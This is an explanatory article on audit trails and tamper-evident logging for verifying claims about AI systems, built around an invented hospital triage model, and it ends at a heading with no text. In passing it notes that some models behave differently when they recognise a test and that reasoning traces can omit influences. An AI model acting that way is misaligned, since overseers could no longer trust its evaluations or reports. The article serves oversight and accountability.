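# Audit trails and procedural transparency: how outsiders verify claims about engineered systems

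## What is an audit trail, and which claims can it support?

An audit trail is a time-ordered log of the steps that people and machines took in designing, building, testing or operating a system. Accountants keep audit trails of payments, airliners carry recorders that store flight data every second, and software teams keep a history of each change to their code. Someone who was not there can use such a log to work out what happened and check the maker's claims about the system. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to keep audit trails, and legislators have begun to require them.

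In an invented example, a company sells a hospital a triage model, a program that ranks patients arriving in the emergency department by how urgently they need a doctor. The company says, "The triage model now in use passed a safety test, and we set the pass mark beforehand." The test used 1,000 past cases in which the patient turned out to be critically ill. The pass mark was 95 per cent, and the model ranked 97 per cent of these patients as urgent.

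That sentence contains four claims, and any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

The first is that the company fixed the pass mark before it saw the results. If it sees a score of 97 per cent and then sets the pass mark at 95, its model could not have failed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how developers should report tests of AI systems, therefore recommends that they publicly register their hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules before running the test.

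The second claim is about identity, that the model in the emergency department is the one that passed. This is hard to establish because a product name can stay the same while the software behind it changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of "deepseek-chat". Customers of the Chinese company DeepSeek have used that name since May 2024, while the company has put several versions of its model behind it. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, and none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer was the one in the safety documents. Instructions and settings matter as well as the model. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveys the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software and AI models. Azarang found none whose default records identify the whole combination of model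 version, instructions, tools and settings by a fingerprint computed from its contents. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for AI models and agents give the combination a version number, but a version number is only a label, and the label that customers use can be moved to a different combination.

Integrity, the third part, means that nobody altered the results afterwards: a 93 did not become a 97.

The last part is completeness, meaning that the company left out no failed runs. Suppose a poor model has a one-in-twenty chance of passing any single run. If the company makes twenty independent runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The company can then publish only a passing run, and every record of that run will be genuine. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines a related problem in public rankings of language models.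 It calculates which published leads are small enough that they could have come from picking the best of several hidden attempts, but does not determine whether any company did this.

Integrity and completeness are separate properties of an audit trail, though people often confuse them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a constructed example in which a software agent sends emails for a firm and keeps a signed log. The signatures are valid and the log lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. Checking the signatures authenticates the three entries but doesn't explain why the fourth email is missing from the log.

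### The diagnosis of 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines an audit trail as a traceable log of steps in a system's operation, and potentially also in its design and testing. It borrows Wikipedia's general definition of traceability, the ability to verify the history, location or application of an item from documented identification. In safety engineering, traceability means links between documents. If a hospital requires that its software never put a patient with chest pain at the bottom of the queue, an auditor should be able to trace that requirement to the part of the software that implements it, and then to the test that checks it. The auditor should also be able to trace a failed test back to the requirement it checks.

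They argued that AI had no such logs at any stage, from framing the problem to running the finished system, so nobody could hold developers to their later claims about their systems. They contrasted this with aviation, and with industries such as nuclear power that follow IEC 61508, a safety standard that specifies the audit trails it requires. Developers could already produce plenty of raw material, such as code changes and logs of training runs, but they had no agreed standard for which of it to keep. The report recommended that standards bodies write one. OpenAI, some of whose staff were co-authors, said at the time that it would be looking to adopt several of the report's mechanisms.

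This has changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats auditability as a principle for AI agents, European law will require providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, and free tools are available. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small software library that developers can attach to a training program with a few lines of code. Its definition of an audit trail is also stricter than the one from 2020, because the log must make later tampering detectable and must link technical events to the approvals and waivers behind them, with the names of the people who gave them. The findings on identity suggest that developers have many more records than they did, but outsiders still have few ways to connect those records to a public claim.

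### Records about a system and records from it

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides the records into two kinds. Records *about* a system, such as design papers, risk assessments, test criteria and staff manuals, cover how people commissioned, built and approved it. Records *from* a system are those it generates as it runs, including its inputs, its outputs and what the user did next. The memo that set the 95 per cent pass mark is a record about the triage model. A log line from 2.14 am, with the model's version number and the queue position it gave a patient, is a record from it.

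Verifying the company's claim requires checking both order and identity. An outsider checks order by comparing the date of the memo with the time of the test run, and identity by comparing the version in the test report with the version in the hospital's live log.

Engineers tend to collect run-time records and neglect the other kind. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems with automated decisions often start outside the model, in the purpose someone chose for it or an assumption nobody questioned. They describe an "unwitting opacity", in which staff do not record such choices because it never occurs to them that anyone will need to know. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hospital scenario in which an AI assistant drafts doctors' visit notes. Months after its introduction, the safety office notices that follow-up for abnormal test results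 has been coming late. The investigators need to know which version and prompt templates were active, how often doctors accepted a draft almost unedited, and who approved the expansion beyond the first small group. In many organisations that information is scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails. Even a perfect trail would give the investigators only the sequence of events, and they would still have to establish from the patients' charts whether the assistant caused the delays.

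Unlike an audit trail, a model card describes a model only as it stood when the card was compiled. It is a short document that a developer publishes with the model, covering its intended uses, test results and limits. An audit report gives an auditor's judgement, also as of a particular date. Both depend on underlying records, and both become outdated. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

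### When a claim is precise enough to check

An audit trail can settle a claim only if the claim is specific. Zhao and colleagues, writing about AI agents, call a claim auditable when it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so no log can settle it.

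The company's triage claim can't be checked as worded, because it names no version, test or records. A checkable version would be something like: "Version 3.2, which has ranked every patient in the department since 1 March, scored at least 95 per cent under a test protocol that the company lodged with the hospital on 10 January. The company ran the test once, and the hospital's own server, the only place where the test can run, logged every attempt." This wording is clumsier and promises less than a casual reader would take from the original, but a single log entry could prove it wrong.

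Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. Contradiction is much easier to reach than support, because one authenticated failed run that the company left out refutes completeness, while no number of genuine passes can establish it. To prove this, they compare two histories with identical surviving records. In the first, the company ran the test once. In the second, it ran the test twice, failed the first time and logged only the second run. Anyone who judges from the records alone must give the same verdict on both histories, and "supported" would be wrong for the second. Supporting the claim therefore requires a record that the company does not write and that would have captured the extra run, which is why the reworded claim includes the hospital's server. The result applies to a simplified model in which independent record-keepers are always accurate.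 Real ones make mistakes, so support is even harder to reach in practice.

### Procedure and substance

A claim about procedure, such as "We ran the test as announced", can be true when a claim about substance, such as "The system is safe", is false. Suppose all four parts of the triage claim are true, so the company described its procedure accurately, but all 1,000 test cases were adults. The hospital also admits children. Infants with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show different early signs from adults, so the model ranks them as low priority, which puts them in danger.

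*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws its examples from automated driving, lists this mismatch between the setting of the evidence and the scope of the claim as a common way for evaluations to fail. Another is measuring an event that does not represent the ability in question. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) states that a claim to meet a threshold fails in real use once the gap between test and real behaviour exceeds the margin by which the model passed. The triage model passed by two points, so a drop of three points on the ward would put it below the pass mark, even though the test records would still be in order.

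A claim can also be correct when the test behind it was too small to support it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 17 published claims that a model shrunk to cost less to run performed about as well as the original. It checked whether each test was large enough to detect the difference that the model's makers called negligible. Whatever the result of that check, it judged several of the 17 claims very probably correct.

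Courts have long distinguished procedural defects from substantive ones. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, notes that the EU's Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. He also reports that an automatic format check, of a kind he had designed earlier, accepted a decision record in which the claim, the rule and the scope were all blank. A well-formed record with false contents passes every check of this sort, so it is weak evidence even about procedure until something outside the record confirms it.

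Procedural claims are useful because they rule out particular ways of cheating, such as moving the pass mark or swapping the model, and because outsiders can check them from records without first agreeing on what "safe" means. Procedural regularity, meaning that one rule fixed in advance governed every case, is useful for the same reasons. To conclude that the system is safe, someone must also argue that the test resembles the ward where the system will be used, and the audit trail can supply only part of that argument.

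### Who can demand an account, and what they receive

Records do little unless somebody is entitled to ask about them. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as bad publicity. For the triage model, the actor is the company, and the forum might be the hospital's board, a medical regulator, a court or a patients' association, each of which would want different information. Posting all its logs on a website would not by itself make the company accountable in this sense, because it might still have no obligation to answer anyone's questions.

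Definitions of accountability differ on what an actor can be punished for. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares Bovens's definition with that of another political scientist, Staffan Lindberg. Lindberg separates punishing an actor for what it did from punishing it for failing to give an account, and counts only the latter as part of accountability. This distinction is useful for anyone who relies on logs. For example, a hospital whose contract penalises missing test records can act on a missing record without first proving that the model harmed anyone.

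What the company gives the forum can take four forms.

| What the company discloses | What the hospital can check for itself | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence: test cases, outputs, logs | The score, by recalculating it | That the company handed over everything |
| The procedure: protocol, pass mark, who ran the test | Whether the test was a sensible one | The results, and that the company followed the protocol |
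| The conclusion: "passed" | Almost nothing | Whoever vouches for it |
| A proof about hidden evidence | That a stated fact holds for records it cannot see | That the hidden records are genuine and complete |

Disclosing the full evidence here would reveal patients' medical histories and possibly trade secrets. Cobbe and colleagues also point out that too much material can obscure as much as secrecy does, whether or not anyone intends it to.

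A conclusion published without its evidence is only as credible as the person vouching for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want independent auditors to examine confidential material and publish their conclusions. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or redacted version. They consider public information insufficient partly because outsiders can rarely tell from it whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

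In a simple version of the fourth form, described by Ojewale and colleagues, an organisation publishes a signed reference to an entry in its private log, together with fingerprints of the files concerned. An auditor can then confirm that the entry exists and that the files match it, without reading either. Zero-knowledge proofs go further, establishing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The company might use one to prove that its sealed test results come to at least 95 per cent. The proof would cover only the sealed results, so a failed run that never went into the file would not affect it.

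## What has to be recorded so that outsiders can reconstruct how a system was made?

Safety engineers answered this question for ordinary software decades ago, with documented links from each requirement to the code and the tests. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, lists the links to keep. Suppose the triage program contains no AI, only rules that programmers wrote by hand, and the hospital worries that a patient with a heart attack will wait too long. The chain for that worry might run like this:

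1. Safety requirement 7 covers the whole system: a patient with chest pain must never be last in the queue.
2. Software requirement 31 translates this for the programmers: if the nurse enters the code for chest pain, the priority must be "urgent" or higher.
3. The design document assigns requirement 31 to one module, which applies this minimum after all the other rules.
4. A test feeds the module 40 invented patients with chest pain, among them a 22-year-old whose other readings are normal.
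5. In validation, nurses rehearse with the finished system, and an assessor compares the result with requirement 7, the original one.

Validation can catch a mistake that the test missed. If a nurse types "tight chest" into the notes and enters no code, the module works as specified, but the patient still ends up last.

An assessor can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody tested, and backwards to find code that is not tied to any requirement. The 2010 edition of the standard recommends such links at its two lower safety levels and "highly recommends" them at the two strictest, where developers who leave them out should agree their reasons with the assessor.

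Makers of medical devices also have to keep a history of the design. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes the American version, the design history file. At every stage the maker documents what the design had to achieve, what the designers produced, who reviewed it, how it performed in tests and what changed afterwards. The file also includes a risk assessment, which the maker updates as new dangers emerge. The level of control required by law depends on the intended use. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant in the highest, and an algorithm that recognises cats would need far more control if its maker sold it for recognising tumours. Since February 2026 the American rules have followed an international standard, ISO 13485, which calls this record the design and development file.

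### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Machine learning breaks the chain at step 3. A trained triage model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training program adjusted until the model's output matched past records. It has no module for chest pain. If the model ranks patients with chest pain too low, the cause may lie in those records. For example, the company may have trained the model to predict who would go to intensive care, when most people with chest pain went home. Cobbe and colleagues warn about such stand-in measures, and give the example of using grade averages to measure a student's success.

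Raji and colleagues list other obstacles. Developers often don't know where a large dataset came from, nobody can identify a requirement by inspecting the weights, and in many projects nobody wrote the requirements down. Engineers also can't change one behaviour at a time. Retraining the model to fix how it handles chest pain may also move stroke patients up or down the queue. The company therefore has to repeat every test after retraining, whereas with hand-written software the links show which tests to repeat after a change.

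A trained model's requirements can still be linked to its tests, but the link that explains its behaviour is lost, and records of the data and training choices must replace it. For a single vital requirement, the company can restore the full chain from requirement to test by adding a hand-written rule that overrides the model.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll developed this wider idea of traceability in a 2021 paper, *Outlining Traceability*. He argues that records must establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, so that they explain why it behaves as it does. Ojewale and colleagues, who draw on Kroll, describe traceability as the ability to work back from a system's behaviour at a given time to the design choices, the data and the people responsible. A link between a requirement and a test can show that the triage model passed, but under Kroll's principle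 the company should also record why it chose intensive care as the outcome to predict.

### Which stages need records

Cobbe and colleagues borrow their approach from English administrative law, in which judges generally ask whether a public body reached its decision properly, not whether they would have made the same decision. They call a system "reviewable" if its records let an outsider review an automated decision in this way. To put the principle into practice, they divide the process into four stages and twelve steps. The right-hand column below applies them to the triage model.

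| Stage | Steps | Possible records for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why the hospital wanted a ranking, the risks it foresaw, its contract with the company |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which past visits the company used, how it filled in missing blood pressures, which versions it tried and dropped |
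| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff training, each ranking and what the nurse did with it, how long the patient waited |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who inspected the system, what they found, what the hospital released and to whom |

Most earlier lists covered only the middle of this table. The first stage matters because a badly written contract can make the later records unobtainable. In an Australian case that Cobbe and colleagues cite, an applicant could not find out how software calculated rental subsidies because it belonged to a supplier that held intellectual property rights in it. A hospital can avoid this by including a right to inspect in the purchase contract.

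Records of the decision-making stage have to show what people actually did. The manual may require a nurse to review every ranking, but if the log shows that nurses accept nearly all of them within two seconds, the manual is a poor guide to how the department works.

They want organisations to keep only records that are relevant to the person who will ask for them, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. Full logs would take vast amounts of storage and would expose patients if they leaked. Patchy records may lead an investigator to blame the one stage that happens to have good documentation. The test is sensible, but it leaves the choice to the organisation, which has to guess years ahead what a court or regulator will want to know.

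Raji and colleagues' framework for audits by a developer's own staff before launch is more definite about who writes what, assigning each document to the auditors, the engineers or both. The auditors begin with an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social effects. They then map who worked on the product and interview them, partly to find assumptions that the official measurements leave out. The engineers supply model cards, which describe the model, and datasheets, which describe each dataset and how it was collected. The auditors try to make the system fail, chart the risks by likelihood and severity, and agree a repair plan with the engineers. An "algorithmic design history file", modelled on the design history file for medical devices, collects all of this so that a reader can reconstruct the main decisions.

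"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" illustrates its audit method with an invented photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that the booth may fail customers who smile differently, such as some autistic people, and that most of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. An outsider reading the audit file could therefore tell that the developer knew about a weakness before launch, which a test score alone would not show.

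When documents are missing, auditors may require the engineers to write them afterwards, or may write them themselves. This completes the file, but a memo written in June about a decision made in January is weak evidence of what anyone thought at the time.

Records also tend to stop at the edge of an organisation. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, note that people usually lose sight of data once it passes to another company's software. An ambulance crew's tablet might send a heart rate to the hospital's records system, which passes it to the triage model. The model then sends a ranking to another supplier's program for allocating beds. If the tablet sent the wrong heart rate, the triage company's own records would show a model that worked correctly. Singh and colleagues propose recording the whole chain, from the inputs to a decision through to its later effects.

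### From documents to events

Ojewale and colleagues break a system's history into events, each of which becomes one entry in a log. The log shows the order in which things happened, which a document written at the end of a stage mostly doesn't. Software generates most of the entries. A training program records the start of a run, each saved copy of the model and each test. Deployment tools record when the model went live, who can use it and any change to its settings. The live service records requests, triggered safety filters and incidents.

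People generate three further types of record. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A waiver permits a departure from the normal rules for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's statement that, for example, the licences are in order. Each record includes the name of the person who decided, the reason, the scope, any conditions and the supporting documents. These records go in the same log as the technical events, so a reader can see whether an approval came before or after the release.

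Every entry has the same core fields: an entry number, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, the model, the dataset, the place of use, and free space for details. Two more fields hold hashes, and a signature is optional. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or a piece of text. Changing a single character changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, which makes later tampering detectable.

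Ojewale and colleagues designed the scheme for language models, but the fields suit the triage model equally well. Five entries might look like this, with the entry numbers and linking hashes left out:

| Time (2026) | Who or what acted | Event | Applies to | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Jan, 09.02 | Company's head of clinical safety | Approval | Test set T-5 | 1,000 critically ill patients; pass mark 95 per cent; one run |
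| 3 Feb, 17.40 | Training program | Model registered | Version 3.2, hash 9f3a…; training set D-12 | Code version and training settings attached |
| 12 Feb, 11.15 | Hospital's test server | Evaluation | Hash 9f3a…; test set T-5 | 970 of 1,000 ranked as urgent |
| 20 Feb, 14.30 | Hospital's medical director | Waiver | Version 3.2, emergency department | No test on children; a nurse checks every ranking of a patient under 16; expires 31 May |
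| 1 Mar, 06.00 | Deployment tool | Deployment completed | Hash 9f3a…; settings hash 71bc… | Live for all patients |

An auditor can see from this that the pass mark was set a month before the result, and that the model that passed in February has the same hash as the one that went live in March. The medical director knew that nobody had tested the model on children, and accepted the risk until the end of May. If there is no new test or waiver by the start of June, the hospital has broken its own condition.

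Software can also check the log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest sets of extra rules for particular sectors, such as one for high-risk systems that requires approval before any deployment. The log above would fail that check because it contains an approval for the test set and a waiver for the missing test on children, but no approval for the release itself.

Logging live use of a busy service can produce millions of entries. One proposal is to keep hashes and redacted summaries of individual requests in the main log and the full text in a separate log with tighter access. The software for this proposal is only a proof of concept, and the proposal leaves open how auditors would use such a log and whether it would change how developers behave.

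### When the system can act

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a search function or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. If the company turned its triage model into an agent, the agent might look up a patient's earlier visits, order a blood test and message a porter. A record of only the first input and the final output would leave out these steps.

Google's guidance on securing agents calls for logs of inputs, each tool call and its parameters, outputs and, where feasible, intermediate reasoning. OpenAI has proposed that users should also get a ledger of the agent's actions, so that they can check its work without approving every step. The order of the steps matters too because, as OpenAI has pointed out, an incident can result from a particular sequence of tool calls without any single failure. For example, a triage agent might be allowed both to read a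 patient's HIV status and to send a porter a summary of the notes. An investigator would see the breach only by reading the two log entries together.

Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. An agent may therefore behave differently in June than it did when the hospital approved it in March, even if nobody has changed its weights or instructions. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs the notes as they were when the agent made it.

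Reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, are useful leads, but a model can leave out something that influenced its action. A log entry showing that the agent ordered a blood test at 2.14 am, together with the laboratory's reply, is much stronger evidence. All these logs contain sensitive material, so the operator has to protect them as carefully as the patient records.

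### Labels and hashes

The most common problem for outsiders is that records don't identify which version of a system each entry is about. Azarang describes an organisation whose own checks missed this problem. Its automated release process approved an AI system based on 14 evidence records, all of which had an empty field for the system's identity. The only identifier left referred to a slot on a server and was the same for two different releases.

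A hash is computed from a file's contents, so it keeps identifying the same file, while a label such as "version 3.2" can come to refer to a different one, as "deepseek-chat" did. Engineers call identifying files by their hashes "content addressing". Labels often stay the same when the file changes. According to earlier research that Azarang cites, about 41 per cent of changes to model weights on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

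For an AI product, Azarang proposes listing in advance which parts must be identical between the tested and live versions and which may differ. A hash of the weights is not enough, because the company could change one instruction from "if in doubt, rank the patient higher" to "avoid ranking patients too high" without touching the weights. Hashing everything doesn't work either, because the test server and the live server have different addresses, so the hashes would never match.

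In an August 2026 preprint, Azarang, an independent researcher, surveyed 47 platforms for such an identity. Twenty of the platforms release conventional software and 27 run AI models or agents. For each one, Azarang checked whether the standard records include a hash of the released file, the name of whoever approved the release, the origin of the parts, and a hash covering the model, instructions, tools and configuration together. Azarang classed each item as recorded by default, recorded only if the customer switches it on, or absent.

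| Recorded by default | Conventional platforms (20) | AI platforms (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the released file | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved the release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Origin of the parts | 0 | 11 |
| Hash of the whole AI configuration | 0 | 0 |

Some records are almost complete but omit details that outsiders need to reconstruct the system. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, hashes the weights together with the instructions and parameters but leaves out the server settings. On Vercel, a hosting company, a release cannot change once it is live, but a customer's routing rules can still send that release's requests to a different model.

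The survey covers what companies state in their documentation, which may differ from what their software does. Azarang used Anthropic's Claude for both the original grading and a second, blind round, so the two rounds may share mistakes. They agreed on 43 of the 47 answers about the whole configuration, and the blind round was stricter on the other four. A single platform that records such a hash would disprove the finding that none do.

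Azarang also checked 30 public software repositories to see whether projects deliver the records they promise. Fifteen use tools that issue attestations, which here means signed statements about what a release process built, and all fifteen declare that they tie their checks to a hash of the released file. Five did so in full, and two published files with hashes but no attestation that Azarang could find. The other eight could not be judged, seven of them because the release page offered only source code. Those seven distribute their finished programs through other public sites, which the study did not examine. So most of the promises that Azarang could check were kept, but an outsider looking only at the release pages could not check the majority. These were conventional releases, where hashing is easiest, so the results are limited evidence of how AI developers would do.

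Customers who use a model over the internet are in an even weaker position because they never receive a file. Abraham and Bucknall also scored their nine companies on how well they disclose changes to models already in use. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with an average of 16.4 out of 37. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, so the main problem is connecting those results to the model that answers a customer's request. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 uses the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can select a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the document doesn't identify which dated version produced the scores.

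Anthropic came closest. Its document for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version, and customers can request that version by a fixed name. But some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also have only the company's word that the fixed name leads to the tested model.

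The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not have. Outsiders could test for such differences themselves, but six of the nine companies have terms of use that forbid or could discourage this. One person did the scoring from public material, and the second author then checked the evidence, so the totals matter less than the fact that links between test and product were repeatedly missing.

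That absence is technically avoidable. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available, so someone who tested a model there in March can request the same version in June. The hash is stronger evidence when the customer can compute it too, because otherwise the customer has to trust the host to run the version it identifies.

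### Letting someone else keep the record

In all these cases the developer or its supplier writes the record. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) describe a training service they built that writes the record itself. The developer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings, but cannot run its own code on the machine. The service trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials, a list of the parts that make up a product. Anyone can check the signature with the service's public key, then check whether a given file is the one on the list.

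Recording added very little time to training. Vandendriessche and colleagues ran training jobs of 13 to 231 seconds on a single computer, and generating the bill of materials added between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds to each. That is about 3 per cent of the shortest job and less than 0.2 per cent of the longest. But hashing takes longer when there is more data, so these figures are not enough to determine how much time the method would add for a large language model.

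The larger drawback is that the prototype accepts only a few standard kinds of training, so a developer with an unusual method has to wait until the operators have vetted it. The triage model, which sorts patients using a table of measurements, would probably fit within these limits, but a frontier model would not. The service also records which data the developer used but does not check their quality, so a biased dataset in the right format gets a valid signature. Anyone who stole the service's private key could forge records for any model.

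The prototype covers only training. If the company delivers the triage model as a file, the hospital can compute the file's hash and find it in the signed list. But if the model stays on the company's servers, the hospital has no file to hash and cannot tell from the bill of materials which model is ranking its patients.

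## How can an outsider tell whether a log has been altered?

Whoever owns an ordinary log file can edit it. Suppose the triage model had ranked only 930 of the 1,000 critically ill patients as urgent, missing the pass mark of 95 per cent. The company could change the log's January entry to "pass mark 90 per cent". The file's modification date would not reveal the edit, because the company controls the computer's clock. A digital signature on each entry would stop a stranger from forging one, but the company holds the signing key and can sign the new version.

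Cryptography can make this edit detectable if someone outside the company holds a short value computed from the log beforehand, but it can't prevent the edit.

### Chaining the entries

The simplest method is a hash chain. The logging software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || entryᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which always outputs 32 bytes. The two bars mean that one text follows the other. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value, h₀. The table shows three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

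| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass mark: 95 per cent (edited to 90) | 4be1 | c07d |
| 2 | Version 3.2 registered | 91aa | 5f32 |
| 3 | 930 of 1,000 ranked as urgent | d6c8 | 08e9 |

If the company edits entry 1 and leaves the hashes alone, an auditor who recomputes the first hash gets c07d, while the log still has 4be1. If the company replaces that hash as well, the mismatch moves to entry 2, because 91aa was computed using 4be1. But if the company replaces all three hashes, the chain is consistent again and the auditor finds nothing wrong.

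The defence is to keep a copy of a hash outside the company's control. If the hospital received d6c8 on 12 February, the company can't produce an altered log that ends in d6c8, because it would need to find a different text with the same hash. That hash protects all three entries, even if the hospital has read none of them. The hospital can also use it to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end. The chain alone doesn't show this, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves. But the company could rewrite the log until it handed over d6c8, so the protection depends on how soon after each entry the company hands over a hash.

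Hash chains take little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small software library that chains the steps of AI-assisted work, so that a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the documents, data changes and model outputs behind it. In a test with 10,000 events, recording took 22.42 microseconds per event, compared with 0.24 for adding the same events to a plain list. Although 93 times as long, this is negligible compared with the tens or hundreds of milliseconds a language model typically takes to answer. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds on a single processor core.

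Nakrani then tampered with 2,000 logs. The test program edited an event in 500 of them, swapped two events in another 500, deleted an event in 500 more and inserted a forged event in the last 500. The check flagged all 2,000. As Nakrani points out, this result follows from the design, so the experiment tests the code more than the idea. The explanation of how the check catches deletions relies on a broken link between events, so it does not cover a deletion at the end of the log.

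Fast recording also helps a forger. With 100,000 events, recording took about 39 microseconds per event, so the owner of a log that size could rebuild it in about four seconds. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could do this, and proposes lodging the latest hash with an independent service as future work. Without that step, the library mainly detects accidental changes and careless forgeries.

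### Checking one entry among a million

A chain is inconvenient for an outsider who wants to check only one entry. To connect entry 3 of a million to the latest hash, the auditor needs the text of every later entry, and in a hospital's log those entries contain other patients' details. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs:

```
                   R
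            /             \
         P                   Q
       /   \               /   \
     A       B           C       D
    / \     / \         / \     / \
   L1  L2  L3  L4      L5  L6  L7  L8
```

L1 to L8 are the hashes of eight log entries. Each letter above them is the hash of the two values below it, so A = H(L1 || L2) and P = H(A || B). The top value, R = H(P || Q), is the root. A change to entry 3 changes L3, B, P and R.

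Suppose the hospital holds R, and the company wants to prove that entry 3, the test result, is in the log. It sends the entry along with an "inclusion proof", which consists of L4, A and Q. The hospital's computer then works up the tree:

1. It hashes entry 3 to get L3.
2. It computes B = H(L3 || L4).
3. It computes P = H(A || B).
4. It computes H(P || Q) and compares the result with R.

If they match, entry 3 was in the log when the company computed R. The company has no feasible way to invent values for L4, A and Q that would make a false entry lead to the same root. The hospital doesn't see the text of the other seven entries, but if entry 4 is very predictable, the hospital could guess it by hashing likely candidates and comparing them with L4. Sensitive logs therefore need the random padding that cryptographers use in commitments.

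Real systems mark each input before hashing it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies a zero byte in front of an entry and a one byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without these markers, the company could join L1 and L2 and present the result as a log entry. Its hash would be A, so a proof could succeed for an entry that nobody had logged.

The proof for a log of eight entries contains three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

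The hospital also needs to know that the company has only added to the log since the hospital last checked it. Suppose the hospital saved the root when there were six entries. Entries 5 and 6 then made up the whole right-hand side of the tree, so the old root was H(P || C). The company now sends a "consistency proof" made up of P, C and D. The hospital checks that H(P || C) equals the old root and that H(P || H(C || D)) equals the new one. Both calculations use the same P and C, which together fix the first six entries, so if both checks succeed, nobody has changed, removed or reordered those entries. A consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂(n) hashes, rounded up, plus one, which is 21 for a million entries.

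### Two versions of the same log

Neither proof stops the company from keeping two logs. Entry 3 could read "970 of 1,000" in the hospital's copy and "930 of 1,000" in the regulator's. Each copy has its own root, and every inclusion and consistency proof for it succeeds. Engineers call this a split view, or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest operator can get round their auditing methods this way, and that people who rely on a log therefore have to trust its operator until some further mechanism addresses this problem.

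The company would have to keep its two audiences from ever comparing roots, because no consistency proof can connect the two trees. If the hospital and the regulator did compare their roots for a log of the same length, they would see different values, and the company's signatures would prove that it had issued both.

In practice, hospitals and regulators rarely compare the roots they receive, so some systems use independent witnesses. A witness is an organisation whose computer stores the latest root it has seen and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof from the old root to the new. The hospital and the regulator accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are five witnesses and a root needs three signatures. Two conflicting roots need six signatures between them, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness would not do.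 If a root needs four signatures, the company has to corrupt at least three witnesses, but two witnesses going offline would hold up every new root.

Witnesses see only hashes, so they can check a log of patient rankings without learning anything about the patients, but they would not notice an entry that made no sense. A monitor downloads every new entry, confirms that the entries produce the signed root, and looks for anything suspicious, such as two approvals for the same test with different pass marks. The company could let almost anyone act as a witness, but it could admit only a few monitors to a log of medical records. For confidential AI records, it is therefore much easier to have outsiders check that nobody has altered the log than to have them check its contents.

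### Web certificates

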